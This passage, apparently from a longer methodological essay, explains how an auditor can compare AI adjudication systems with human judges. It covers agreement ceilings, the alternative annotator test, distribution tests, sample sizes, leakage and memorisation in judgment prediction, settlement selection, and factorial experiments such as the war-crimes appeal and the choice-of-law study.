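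Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. Success varied even within a dataset. In describing photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. An auditor should expect the same unevenness in legal work, and test findings about a claimant's medical condition separately from findings about her work history.

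Lopsided outcomes can distort this test as well. When people rated a set of news summaries for factual consistency, they gave the top score 89 per cent of the time. The model that ranked lowest on the usual measure of correlation ranked highest on this test, because it also gave nearly every summary the top score. Calderon and colleagues suggest correcting for this by giving rarer outcomes more weight.

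The test is also limited by the human judges it uses. If an auditor chooses careless or inconsistent judges, the software may beat them easily, so she has to publish how well they agreed with one another. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, a machine that always gives the annotators' majority answer gets a perfect score. This machine, which also sets the agreement ceiling, gets that score even when the majority has misread the law.

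Courts also rarely have the same three judges decide every case. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version for cases decided by different people, provided each case has at least three human decisions. A computer samples the cases at random, picks three human decisions for each, and replaces one with the software's decision. It calculates alpha for the all-human and mixed panels, and repeats the procedure hundreds of times. The software passes if, in at least 95 per cent of the repetitions, the swap increases disagreement by less than 10 per cent. Judges with an alpha of 0.60 have a disagreement of 0.40, so the mixed panels' alpha could fall to just above 0.56.

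Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, 35 per cent of the model-dataset pairs passed, rising to 47 per cent when each model used its best prompt. One image dataset had known correct labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. Eight of the nine setups that matched or exceeded human accuracy passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. That is reassuring, but many legal disputes don't have a correct answer in the way that these images do.

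This version suits an experiment with busy judges because about 100 items were often enough. With three decisions per item, 30 judges would each read ten files. Yes-or-no decisions need more items, because chance matches are more common with only two outcomes. The test also becomes unreliable when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. On a badly divided court, the auditor might have to skip the test and report that the judges agree too little for a meaningful comparison.

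### Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) measured 54 language models against human agreement. The "judges" in the title grade answers and do not decide disputes. The models compared machine-written answers with reference answers and scored them as wrong, partly right or right, and three trained people did the same for all 1,994 answers. A court seldom has a reference answer to compare a decision with. The results don't show how well these models would judge a case, but the method and its weaknesses are relevant to an audit.

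Han and colleagues first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models met it. Correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equal, so a program that added two years to every sentence a judge imposed would correlate perfectly with her sentences. The researchers therefore also calculated each model's average kappa with the three people and compared it with the people's kappa with one another, which they put at 0.801. They called 23 models "human-like" because their kappas were within one standard deviation of the human average. They called four more "super-consistent" because their kappas, from 0.804 to 0.813, were above that range.

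The term means that the model agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. It is misleading because it has nothing to do with giving the same answer each time. Han and colleagues suggest that such models may be more reliable than any one person, or may be missing subtleties that cause people to disagree, and say that their benchmark cannot determine which. The majority machine also meets this definition, so an auditor shouldn't read the label as a sign of superior judgment.

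The human range also rests on very little evidence, because its standard deviation comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of the three people. One model was classed as "super-consistent" with a kappa of 0.804, while GPT-4.5 was classed as only "human-like" with 0.806. When the researchers widened the human range to one and a half standard deviations, no model counted as super-consistent.

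### Sentences, damages and other amounts

Exact matches are rare when the outcome is a number, such as a prison sentence or an award of damages, so counting them reveals little. An auditor who has figures from many judges for the same case, and can run the software on it repeatedly, can compare the two distributions. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, using members of the public instead of judges. Their 25 questions concerned what is legally reasonable, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. About half of the 500 participants estimated the reasonable amount, and the rest estimated the ideal amount. The researchers then asked 26 models for the reasonable amount, 20 times per question, and compared the answers with those of the first group.

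They used three statistical tests, because two sets of numbers can differ in several ways:

| Test | What it measures | Striking example | Questions with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown–Forsythe | Whether one set is more spread out | Share of a carmaker's profits to spend on safety: people varied far more than models | 20 of 25 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | The largest gap between the shares of each set that fall at or below some figure | Hourly fee for a charity's lawyer: a gap of 75 percentage points | 23 of 25 |
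| Brunner–Munzel | How often a random model answer exceeds a random human answer | Days of detention before deporting an immigrant: 94% of the time | 19 of 25 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of judges and the share of software runs that give a prison sentence of each length or less, and finds the length at which the gap is widest. If 80 per cent of judges would give a robber five years or less, but only 30 per cent of the software's runs do, the gap at five years is 50 percentage points. The test can detect any kind of difference between the two distributions, whereas the Brown–Forsythe test measures only differences in spread and the Brunner–Munzel test detects only whether one side tends to be higher.

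All three tests found a significant difference on 16 of the 25 questions, but only four questions had a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of 50 points or more. Each comparison used more than 200 human answers and, for most questions, about 500 model answers, and in samples this large even a modest difference is significant. The model answers also came from repeated runs of the same 26 systems, so they were less independent than answers from 500 separate people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

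The models' answers were usually much more tightly clustered than people's. Most models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice, and $50 was by far their most common price for a permit to demonstrate in a park. Patel and colleagues measured clustering by the median distance of the answers from the middle one. For the permit, this was $75 among people and zero among models. Of the 22 questions with listed figures, the models were closer together than people on 13, level with them on four and further apart on five. One of those five was immigrant detention, where the median distance was 60 days among models and 8 among people.

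Patel and colleagues observe that the models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the models would still apply the rule in exceptional cases, which the one-line questions could not test. A court might welcome software that always allows 24 hours' notice in ordinary cases, because it would treat tenants equally. But the same software would be a bad adjudicator if it still answered 24 hours when a pipe had burst or the tenant was seriously ill.

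The direction of the differences is more worrying. The median model would allow 90 days of immigrant detention, compared with 10 for the median person, and a 12-week wait for a criminal trial, compared with 6. It would let an employer stop a former employee from joining a competitor for 12 months instead of 6, and would have a carmaker spend 5 per cent of profits on extra safety features instead of 15. Patel and colleagues see a tendency to favour governments and possibly companies, but caution that they did not choose the questions to test for this. They also conclude that the models track human judgment fairly well and that no typical answer is wildly different from the human one, but this is hard to reconcile with the ninefold gap on detention.

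The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. This similarity in opinion does not show how the models would treat litigants from those groups. Since the participants were members of the public, the study also cannot show whether judges would have differed from the models in the same way.

An auditor who uses these tests has to apply them to each case separately, as Patel and colleagues did with their questions. Suppose judges give a robber seven years and a fraudster three, while the software gives the robber three and the fraudster seven. If the auditor pools the sentences, the two distributions are identical and every test shows a perfect match, even though the software differs from the judges by four years in each case.

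### How many cases an audit needs

Every agreement rate comes from a sample of cases, and another sample would have given a slightly different rate. For a margin of error *m* at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the number of cases needed is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the agreement rate that the auditor expects. To measure a rate of about 90 per cent to within 3 points, she needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 cases. A margin of 1 point takes nine times as many, nearly 3,500.

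A sample of 384 cases may be too small to measure agreement precisely for rare outcomes or for separate groups of claimants. If judges deny 5 per cent of claims, the sample will contain about 19 denials, and if the software matches the judge on 90 per cent of those, the margin of error is about 13 points. To measure agreement to within 3 points for claimants with lawyers and for those without, the auditor needs about 384 cases from each group. In the earlier example, the rate of 50 per cent for the 20 claimants without lawyers has a margin of about 22 points. A sample of 384 is also too small to show with confidence that software scoring 78 per cent falls short of an agreement ceiling of 81, because the score has a margin of about 4 points.

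Rare but serious errors, such as denying benefits to someone who is plainly entitled to them, need a different calculation. If the true rate of such errors is *r*, the chance that an auditor finds none in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *r* is close to 3/*n*, so finding none is still compatible with any error rate up to about that figure. A sample of 100 cases may be enough for the alternative annotator test, but if the auditor finds no serious errors in it, the true rate could still be 3 per cent. After 300 such cases it could be 1 per cent, and lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take 3,000 cases without a serious error.

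The rule assumes that the auditor drew the cases at random from those the software will decide, and that she would have recognised a serious error. Even if both assumptions hold, an agency that finds no serious errors in 300 test cases and then uses the software for 50,000 claims a year could be making 500 serious errors annually.

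## Testing a system on cases that courts have already decided

Having judges decide 3,000 cases just for an audit would be very expensive. Courts have already decided far more cases than that, and many publish their judgments. The cheapest audit therefore gives the system old case files without the judgments and counts how often its answers match the recorded ones. Researchers call this legal judgment prediction. Most of their systems have predicted judgments rather than decided cases, but the test works the same way for both kinds of system and has the same faults.

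### From six facts to whole judgments

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) describes an early and famous version of this test, in which a statistical model and legal experts each tried to predict the outcome of every case argued in the US Supreme Court's 2002 term. The model consisted of decision trees fitted to 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices. It used six facts about each case: the appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner (the party seeking to overturn the ruling below), the type of respondent, whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional. The experts could use any information they liked. The model predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes correctly, and the experts 59.1 per cent.

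The 83 experts were well qualified, and 38 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. In a companion article, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004) trace much of the model's advantage to Justice O'Connor, who often held the deciding vote and whom the experts found hardest to predict. Across the votes of all nine justices, the model and the experts were almost equally accurate, at 66.7 and 67.9 per cent. The comparison covered only 68 cases from one term. The Court has also historically ruled for petitioners at least 66 per cent of the time, according to the newsletter Legalytics, so someone who picked the petitioner in every case would probably have beaten the experts on case outcomes too.

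Later researchers used more cases and more text. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that used short word sequences and topics from the court's judgments to predict whether the court had found a violation. The model was right 79 per cent of the time on average. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) covers 28,009 American cases from 1816 to 2015. For each term, the researchers trained their model only on earlier terms, and it predicted 70.2 per cent of the outcomes correctly. Always guessing that the Court would affirm would have been right about 60 per cent of the time.

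Language models have since predicted the Supreme Court's decisions more accurately. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained one on about fifteen years of decisions, briefs and transcripts of oral argument. It correctly predicted 82 per cent of the outcomes in the term that began in October 2024, compared with 76 per cent for a website that pools human forecasts. The Court decides only 50 to 60 such cases a term, so the difference amounts to about three cases. The pooled human forecasts were better at predicting individual justices' votes, with 80 per cent correct compared with the model's 74 per cent.

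An automated adjudicator also has to write judgments, and *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. It pairs 7,351 Chinese trial judgments with the judgments on appeal. A model receives the trial judgment and a summary of any new facts, then drafts the appeal court's decision. The best system used the language model Qwen3 in four separate stages to identify the disputed issues, look up statutes, predict the result and write the judgment. It chose correctly between upholding and reversing in 67.2 per cent of 1,000 test cases, compared with 61.4 per cent for the same model working in one step. Two models built specially for Chinese law scored 35 and 37 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

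Half of the test cases were reversals, although the appeal courts had reversed only 10.7 per cent of the judgments in the full collection. A program that upheld every judgment would score 50 per cent on the test and 89 per cent on the full collection.

### Facts written after the decision

A court usually finishes writing its statement of the facts after deciding who wins. If the arbitrator in the bakery case has decided for Reyes, her statement will probably mention the telephone call and Hill's email of thanks, but if she has decided for Hill, she may write only that Reyes replaced two beams without written agreement. Both statements would be true, and a reader could guess the result from either.

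Many researchers have tried to limit this problem by removing the legal reasoning and keeping the facts. The benchmark *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) does this, which makes the task harder, but the facts it keeps still come from the court's own decision. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, only 12 of which did. Aletras and colleagues found that the facts of a case predicted the outcome best and took this as support for legal realism, but some of that predictive power may come from how the court described the facts after it had decided.

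Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured the leak in 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Their models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts that a language model had extracted from the judgment, with instructions to leave out the outcome. Even so, legally trained readers found language that revealed the result in 25.6 per cent of the test claims. The researchers then listed 200 giveaway phrases, such as "claimant failed to", out of the 5,000 that their best simple model used. They scored each version of that model out of 100, giving wins, losses and other outcomes equal weight:

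| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on all 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Trained on the 200 giveaway phrases alone | 56.1 |
| Trained on everything, tested without the giveaways | 60.9 |
| Trained again without the giveaways | 61.6 |

The second row shows that a program can do nearly as well as the full model by looking for traces of the verdict. Watson and colleagues find the last row encouraging, because the model's performance barely dropped when it had to learn from other phrases.

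That conclusion depends on the list of giveaways, which a language model drew up. When two legal reviewers checked 30 phrases, the model agreed with one on 67 per cent and with the other, a law professor, on only 53 per cent. Many real clues may have stayed in the text. The list also includes "unauthorised deduction from", which could simply identify a type of wage claim. Deleting phrases also cannot restore facts that the judge left out, such as the telephone call in a decision for Hill.

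The better method is to test the system on the case file as it stood before judgment. Medvedeva and colleagues did this for the European Court of Human Rights in 2021, and Watson and colleagues report that performance dropped. They add that the drop may be partly because the earlier documents lacked facts that the court learned later. Outside researchers can rarely obtain claim forms and replies, but a court that audits its own system already has them, so its main tasks are protecting the parties' privacy and removing every document dated after the decision.

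In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 American civil cases and made a new forecast at each document, using only the record up to that point. The model chose between a win for the plaintiff, a loss and a settlement. It was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for always guessing settlement. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 per cent, it was right at least 95 per cent of the time, but it was that confident about only one document in twenty.

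AppellateGen still has the leak. Its summaries of new facts come entirely from the appeal judgment, so they contain what the court accepted. A real appeal court receives competing evidence and has to decide which to believe.

### Judgments the model may have read

A language model's training text can include the judgments used to test it, so the model could answer correctly from memory. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) shows how much case law models can retain. In its test, the model chooses which of five statements gives the holding of an American case, meaning the legal rule that the case stands for. Given only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly 74.4 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

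A model that has a full passage to read may not be relying on its memory of the case. When the researchers replaced the real case names and citations with invented ones, the score of one strong model, pplx-decider, fell only from 90.1 to 89.4. Every auditor should run this check, which takes little effort. It cannot show whether a case was in the model's training data, and a model might still recognise a well-known dispute from its facts.

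Another check is to ask a model to pick the original wording of a test question from several versions. A model that had never seen the question should do no better than chance. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) uses this method on a set of tax-law problems and adds a newly written set that no model can have memorised. New problems work well in tax law because the statute often fixes the answer, but an auditor who invented new disputes about waiver would have to pay judges to decide them.

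A more general fix is to use only cases decided after the model's training data ends. Katz and colleagues could enforce a similar rule because they trained their own model, but users of a commercial language model have to rely on the date its developer gives. There may also be few recent cases, and some become unusable with each new model trained on later data. Yang and colleagues tested models released in 2025 on judgments from 2021 to 2024 that a Chinese government website publishes. Some of the models could have been trained on these judgments, but their scores were modest, so this probably didn't help them much.

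### Forecasts of pending cases

An auditor can deal with both leaked facts and memorised judgments by recording the system's answers before the court decides. This also prevents anyone from adjusting the test to fit the outcome. The 2002 project posted its forecasts online before oral argument. More recently, a National Law Review article published forecasts from three legal AI products for *Chatrie v. United States*, a dispute over police access to phone location data, while the Supreme Court was still considering the case. All three predicted a reversal, two by five votes to four and one by seven to two.

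Human forecasts of the same cases give the auditor an idea of how predictable those cases were. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025) invited the public to compete with language models that The Economist had asked about pending cases. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), Josh Blackman recalls that the best players in his prediction league, FantasySCOTUS, got up to 85 per cent of cases right. The best of many players will have had some luck, so the average or pooled forecast is a fairer comparison.

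Advance forecasts can still make a system look better than it is. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. Much of the models' success in predicting individual justices' votes came from relying on the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than analyzing the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court later resolved on narrow technical grounds.

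The main drawback is time. Even a full Supreme Court term of 55 cases leaves a margin of error of about 10 percentage points around a score of 82 per cent. A busy trial court would supply more cases, but the auditor should keep the forecasts sealed, as the Social Security Administration did with its award predictions, so that they don't influence the judges.

### Disputes that never reach judgment

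Most disputes end without a trial, and those that remain are not a random selection. George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the classic explanation in 1984. Parties go to trial when their estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by more than they would save by settling. In symbols, if the plaintiff puts his chance of winning an amount *J* at *p*, the defendant puts it at *q*, and a hearing would cost them *C* in total, they have no room to settle when

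(*p* − *q*) × *J* > *C*

Suppose a hearing over the $6,000 would cost Reyes and Hill $1,000 each. If both think Reyes has a 90 per cent chance of winning, he should accept anything above $4,400 (his expected $5,400 less his costs), and Hill should be willing to pay up to $6,400. They will probably settle. But if Hill thinks his chance is only 40 per cent, she will pay no more than $3,400, which is less than he will accept, and the case goes to the arbitrator. Such disagreements are most likely when the result is hard to predict, so close cases should be overrepresented in published judgments.

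The evidence supports a more complicated version of this. Lera and colleagues found that cases which were hard to predict at the outset lasted longer, but that cases of low to middling uncertainty settled most often. The clearest cases settled less often, perhaps because defendants with no answer to a claim defaulted and courts dismissed hopeless claims. The researchers point out that part of this pattern follows from how they measured uncertainty. Most of Stiglitz's forecasts for the Supreme Court put the chance of reversal a little above 50 per cent, as Priest and Klein would expect. That Court also chooses which cases to hear, adding a second layer of selection.

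An auditor risks testing a system on cases unlike those it will handle in use. A program that handles every claim filed in a small-claims court will receive many undefended debt claims, and it must notice when one is improper even though nobody has objected. It could score well on contested judgments without ever being tested on that task. AppellateGen similarly omits appeals that ended in mediation or withdrawal, because they produced no full judgment. Bail research has a related problem, called selective labels, because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released.

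The solution is to draw a random sample from all the cases filed, including those that settled. Lera and colleagues did this and counted settlement as an outcome, which works well for testing a predictor but not an adjudicator. If Reyes and Hill settle for $4,000, that shows what they were willing to accept, not what an arbitrator would have awarded. The auditor therefore has to pay judges to decide the settled cases in her sample, often from files that the parties never completed. She can avoid this cost only if the system will handle only cases that reach a hearing, because past hearings are then the right population to test it on.

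### One recorded answer per case

Even a complete file from a properly drawn sample usually records only one judge's decision. Some of the system's apparent errors are therefore disagreements with the judge who happened to hear the case, and the auditor cannot determine the agreement ceiling from the recorded judgments alone.

Lera and colleagues found that information about the judge added little to their forecasts once the model had the record and the outcomes of similar cases. This is weak evidence that judges are interchangeable, because the model described judges by their experience and past win rates, which would miss many of the differences in how they weigh particular facts. The researchers also warn against concluding that judges don't matter.

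To find out how much the choice of judge matters, the auditor can ask fresh judges to decide some of the old cases again without telling them the result. Suppose the system differs from the record in 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims. In the other 800, a fresh judge would agree with both the system and the original judge or with neither, so only the 200 can show which of them is closer to a fresh judge. If the fresh judges side with the system in about 100 of the 200, it matches them about as well as the original judge did. At two hours a file, deciding the 200 again takes 400 hours of judges' time, compared with 2,000 for all the cases. The auditor should mix in some of the 800 so that the judges can't assume every file is disputed.

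Fresh judges also need enough information. Watson and colleagues asked two legally trained readers to predict outcomes from the same summaries the models used. The readers scored about 51, and the best model scored 62. The summaries of the facts averaged around 80 words or word fragments, so the result shows how little anyone could reliably infer from them, not that the software was the better judge. Even a fresh judge who reads the full file can't see and hear the witnesses as the original judge did.

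### What a high score supports

If a system scores close to the ceiling on a random sample of complete files, all from cases decided after its training, the auditor can say that the system would usually have reached the same result as the court in cases of that kind. This finding is valuable to a litigant considering a settlement, and it may justify the expense of further tests. It holds only while the law and the mix of cases stay roughly the same. Yang and colleagues began their collection in 2021 because China's Civil Code and important changes to its criminal law took effect that year.

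The score does not show that the court was right, or that the system can justify its results. A separate language model graded the drafts in AppellateGen and gave even the most accurate system only 2.6 out of 5 for logical reasoning.

A high score also doesn't show that the system used the facts and law that should decide a case. The 2002 model beat the experts without any information about precedent or the details of a dispute. That term, the Supreme Court heard two challenges to the use of race in university admissions, one at a law school and the other in an undergraduate programme. The two cases were identical on the model's six facts, so it predicted that Justice O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. She voted to reverse in the undergraduate case but to uphold the law school's policy, and the model's data included no reason to treat the two applicants differently.

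## Experiments in which judges and machines decide the same cases

Unlike the 2002 model, a system that reads the whole file has the facts it needs to tell similar cases apart. An auditor can test whether it uses them by changing the file. In a factorial experiment, the auditor varies two or more features of one case independently and measures how much each affects the decision. A 2 × 2 design has two versions of each of two features, which makes four versions of the case.

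Deleting the telephone call or Hill's email from the bakery file was a simple version of this. It is harder with human judges, because an arbitrator who reads the file both with and without the call will realise what the auditor is testing. The auditor therefore randomly assigns each judge one version and compares the groups. Software can read every version, each in a fresh session.

The drawback is that the auditor learns about groups of judges, not individuals. If half the judges who read one version grant the claim, every judge in that group may have been undecided, or half may have been sure it should be granted and the other half sure it should be denied.

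### One appeal in four versions

Posner and Saran tested GPT-4o with an experiment that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed for US federal judges. Thirty-one judges at a Harvard programme each had 50 minutes and a tablet with the documents to decide an appeal at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried war crimes from the Balkan wars of the 1990s. The case was fictitious but closely modelled on a real one. The *Online Appendix* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2026) contains the full materials.

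The defendant was the top general of a state neighbouring Bosnia. He had sent ammunition and fuel to an armed group there and arranged salaries for its officers, knowing that the group was committing grave crimes against civilians. The trial court had sentenced him to 27 years for aiding and abetting those crimes. Both sides agreed that he had not aimed his help at any particular crime, so the appeal depended on whether the law required such "specific direction".

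The first factor was precedent. Some judges received *Vasiljević*, an earlier decision of the same court that favoured the general because it described aiding and abetting as acts specifically directed at a crime. The others received *Šainović*, which rejected specific direction as a requirement. Both precedents were weak. The remark in *Vasiljević* appeared in a passage defining a different form of liability, and the defence could point out that the man convicted in *Šainović* had helped soldiers of his own army and had been at the scene.

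The second factor was the general, whose character was irrelevant to the legal question. In one version he was Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. In the other he was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who told the trial court that his "only regret about the war is that too few of Serbia's enemies died".

The judges upheld the conviction at these rates:

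| | Precedent for the general | Precedent against him |
|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |

The auditor calculates a factor's effect by averaging the differences it makes in the two rows or columns. Replacing Horvat with Vuković raised the rate by 25 points under the favourable precedent and 64 under the unfavourable one, an average of 44. Replacing the favourable precedent with the unfavourable one lowered the rate by 14 points for Horvat, which is the wrong direction, and raised it by 25 for Vuković, an average of 6.

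Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, report a gap of 45 per cent between the two defendants, which matches the table when all the judges are pooled regardless of precedent. They found no detectable effect of precedent, although the law professors they surveyed had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons concentrated on precedent and policy, so a reader of those reasons would probably have made the same wrong prediction as the professors.

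With 6 to 11 judges in each cell, the margin of error on either effect is roughly 30 points. The effect of sympathy is clearly above zero, but it could be anywhere from about 15 to 73 points. The effect of precedent could be anywhere from 23 points in the wrong direction to 35 points in the right one. The experiment therefore shows that these judges did not follow precedent closely, but not that they ignored it.

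The records also contain some inconsistencies. The appendix lists 32 decisions, one more than the 31 judges in the article. Three judges seem to have entered a reversal by mistake, since their reasons argue for upholding the conviction. A fourth wrote only that there had not been enough time to form a judgment, but that answer is also recorded as a reversal. Correcting the three likely mistakes reduces the effect of sympathy from 44 points to 38 and changes the effect of precedent from plus 6 points to minus 4. The main finding survives, but the human benchmark for a machine can shift by as much as 10 points depending on how those three decisions are recorded.

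A larger experiment supports the result on precedent. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann (2021) describes an experiment in which 299 judges from seven countries, including the United States, France, India and China, decided an international criminal appeal. A computer randomly assigned each judge one of three precedents, and the study's subtitle reports "No Precedent Effects". With about 100 judges for each precedent, comparisons between any two have a margin of error of around 14 percentage points, so the study would probably have detected a strong effect.

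### Students, judges and GPT-4o

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2023), Spamann and Klöhn also gave the war-crimes appeal to 91 students at elite US law schools. The students responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, whereas the judges did the reverse. The two groups also looked at the documents in different patterns. Spamann and Klöhn directly tested the hypothesis that the two groups behaved alike and strongly rejected it. This is the right test because an effect can be significant in one group and insignificant in the other even when the groups behave alike.

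According to Posner and Saran, GPT-4o, like the students, responded to precedent and not to the general's character. GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90 per cent of cases and the students in 85 per cent, according to *Study*, a press report by Tech.co. The judges' decisions matched their precedent in 16 of 32 cases, the rate expected by chance.

These rates convert easily into effects. If a decider follows the precedent in a share *F* of decisions, and equal numbers of decisions fall in each version, then

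effect of precedent = 2*F* − 1

A rate of 90 per cent corresponds to an effect of 80 points, and a rate of 85 per cent to an effect of 70. The judges' effect is 6 points rather than zero because their cells were unequal. If the press figures are right, the effects for GPT-4o and the students are both far above 35 points, the largest effect consistent with the judges' data. The contrast over precedent is therefore much too large to be explained by the small sample of 31 judges.

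An agreement rate would have given a quite different impression. Here is how three simple programs would score against the 32 recorded decisions:

| Program | Matches the judge | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always upholds the conviction | 20 of 32 (63%) | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the precedent | 16 of 32 (50%) | 100 | 0 |
| Upholds for Vuković, reverses for Horvat | 23 of 32 (72%) | 0 | 100 |

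The first program does not use the case file, yet it scores higher than the second, which always applies the latest case law. The third scores highest because it copies how the judges respond to the defendant, which no court would list as a requirement for such a program. An auditor who saw only the middle column of percentages could not tell that the three programs decide cases on different grounds.

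One weakness of the comparison with GPT-4o is that "sympathy" combines several changes. Horvat and Vuković differ in nationality, remorse and later career, and each version gives one side's lawyers an extra paragraph about the defendant's attitude. The judges may have reacted to one of these differences or to all of them, and the 2 × 2 design cannot separate their effects. To test for prejudice against Serbs, an auditor would also need versions with a remorseful Serb and an unrepentant Croat.

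The judges and the model also worked under different conditions. *Cyber-U* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) describes the model's material as the facts, the briefs, a summarised lower-court opinion and a summarised statute. The judges had links to the complete documents, which were too long to read in 50 minutes, in a field of law that Spamann hoped they did not know. Three of them complained about the time. One, who had voted to uphold Horvat's conviction, wrote that the outcome could have been "completely different if allowed the typical review time". Haste may therefore explain some of the judges' indifference to precedent. It can't explain all of it if the students had the same time limit, but the experiment still compares a model with hurried judges.

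GPT-4o's training data may also have included the experiment. Spamann and Klöhn published their article in 2016, well before OpenAI trained the model, and the real case behind the fictitious one is on the public record. Changing the names, as the tests of memory changed the citations, would have been an easy precaution.

### Asking GPT-4o to judge like a judge

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by changing its instructions. They asked it in one attempt to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another to take sympathy into account. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they edited, they report that GPT-4o remained formalist throughout. Even when it acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

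Asking for a prediction changes the question. A judge deciding whether a conviction should stand looks to the law, but someone predicting what federal judges would do needs to know how they behave. Even a perfect formalist could forecast that judges would be lenient to Horvat. Neither GPT-4o nor the law professors made that forecast. A model that has learned about judges mainly from what lawyers write about them might well make the same mistake as the professors, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

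The summary also suggests that formalism is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture, but a few unsuccessful prompts cannot establish that. The architecture is the arrangement of the network's parts, and a developer can train one architecture to behave in many ways. The tendency could come from the training text, from later training that rewards the answers developers prefer, or from the particular prompts. Whatever the cause, an auditor needs to treat the instructions as part of the system and test the version that the court will use.

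### Which state's law applies to a car accident

The war-crimes appeal depended on an uncertain legal question. Daniel Klerman and Spamann used a case with clearer law in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), giving 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit over a car accident connected to more than one state. The judges first had to choose which state's law applied, an issue lawyers call choice of law.

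The law that governs a car accident can depend on which state's court hears the case. Suppose two Nebraskans collide in Kansas. A Wyoming court follows an old rule, *lex loci delicti*, and applies the law of the place where the accident happened, which is Kansas. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. This test is a standard, and it may well lead the court to apply Nebraska law, because both drivers live there.

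The researchers varied three features of the case to make eight versions (a 2 × 2 × 2 design): whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, whether the accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska or the reverse, and whether the facts made the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic. Swapping Kansas and Nebraska controls for a preference for one state's law, because a judge with that preference would choose the same law both times, while one who followed the doctrine would switch.

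Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered. According to the abstract of the journal version, Klerman and Spamann (2024), judges followed the law about 77 per cent of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than 50 per cent under South Dakota's standard.

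*Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the task with language models. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state 100 per cent of the time in both courts, compared with 52 per cent for the judges. The other models' results varied, so GPT-5's score cannot be generalized to language models as a class.

The overall rate of 52 per cent probably doesn't mean that the judges were guessing, although guessing between two states would produce a similar figure. If both studies counted in the same way and about half of the judges sat in each state, an overall rate of 52 per cent and a Wyoming rate of 77 per cent would put the South Dakota rate at about 27 per cent. The South Dakota judges would then have applied the law of the place of the accident about 73 per cent of the time, almost as often as the Wyoming judges. In a post about the study with the same title, Spamann and Klerman (2023) likewise report that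 judges who should have used the modern standard tended to decide according to the old rule.

So the judges may have been consistent with one another while responding very little to the difference between the two courts, though GPT-5 did respond to it. An auditor who tested only Wyoming cases would have seen that the judges did fairly well and GPT-5 did perfectly, but would have missed that most of the judges' success there came from a habit that failed them in South Dakota.

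The score of 100 per cent also depends on treating one answer under the standard as correct. That is reasonable for a test designed to have one, but in many disputes good lawyers would disagree about which state has the most significant relationship. GPT-5's performance on those disputes could not be scored as a percentage correct.

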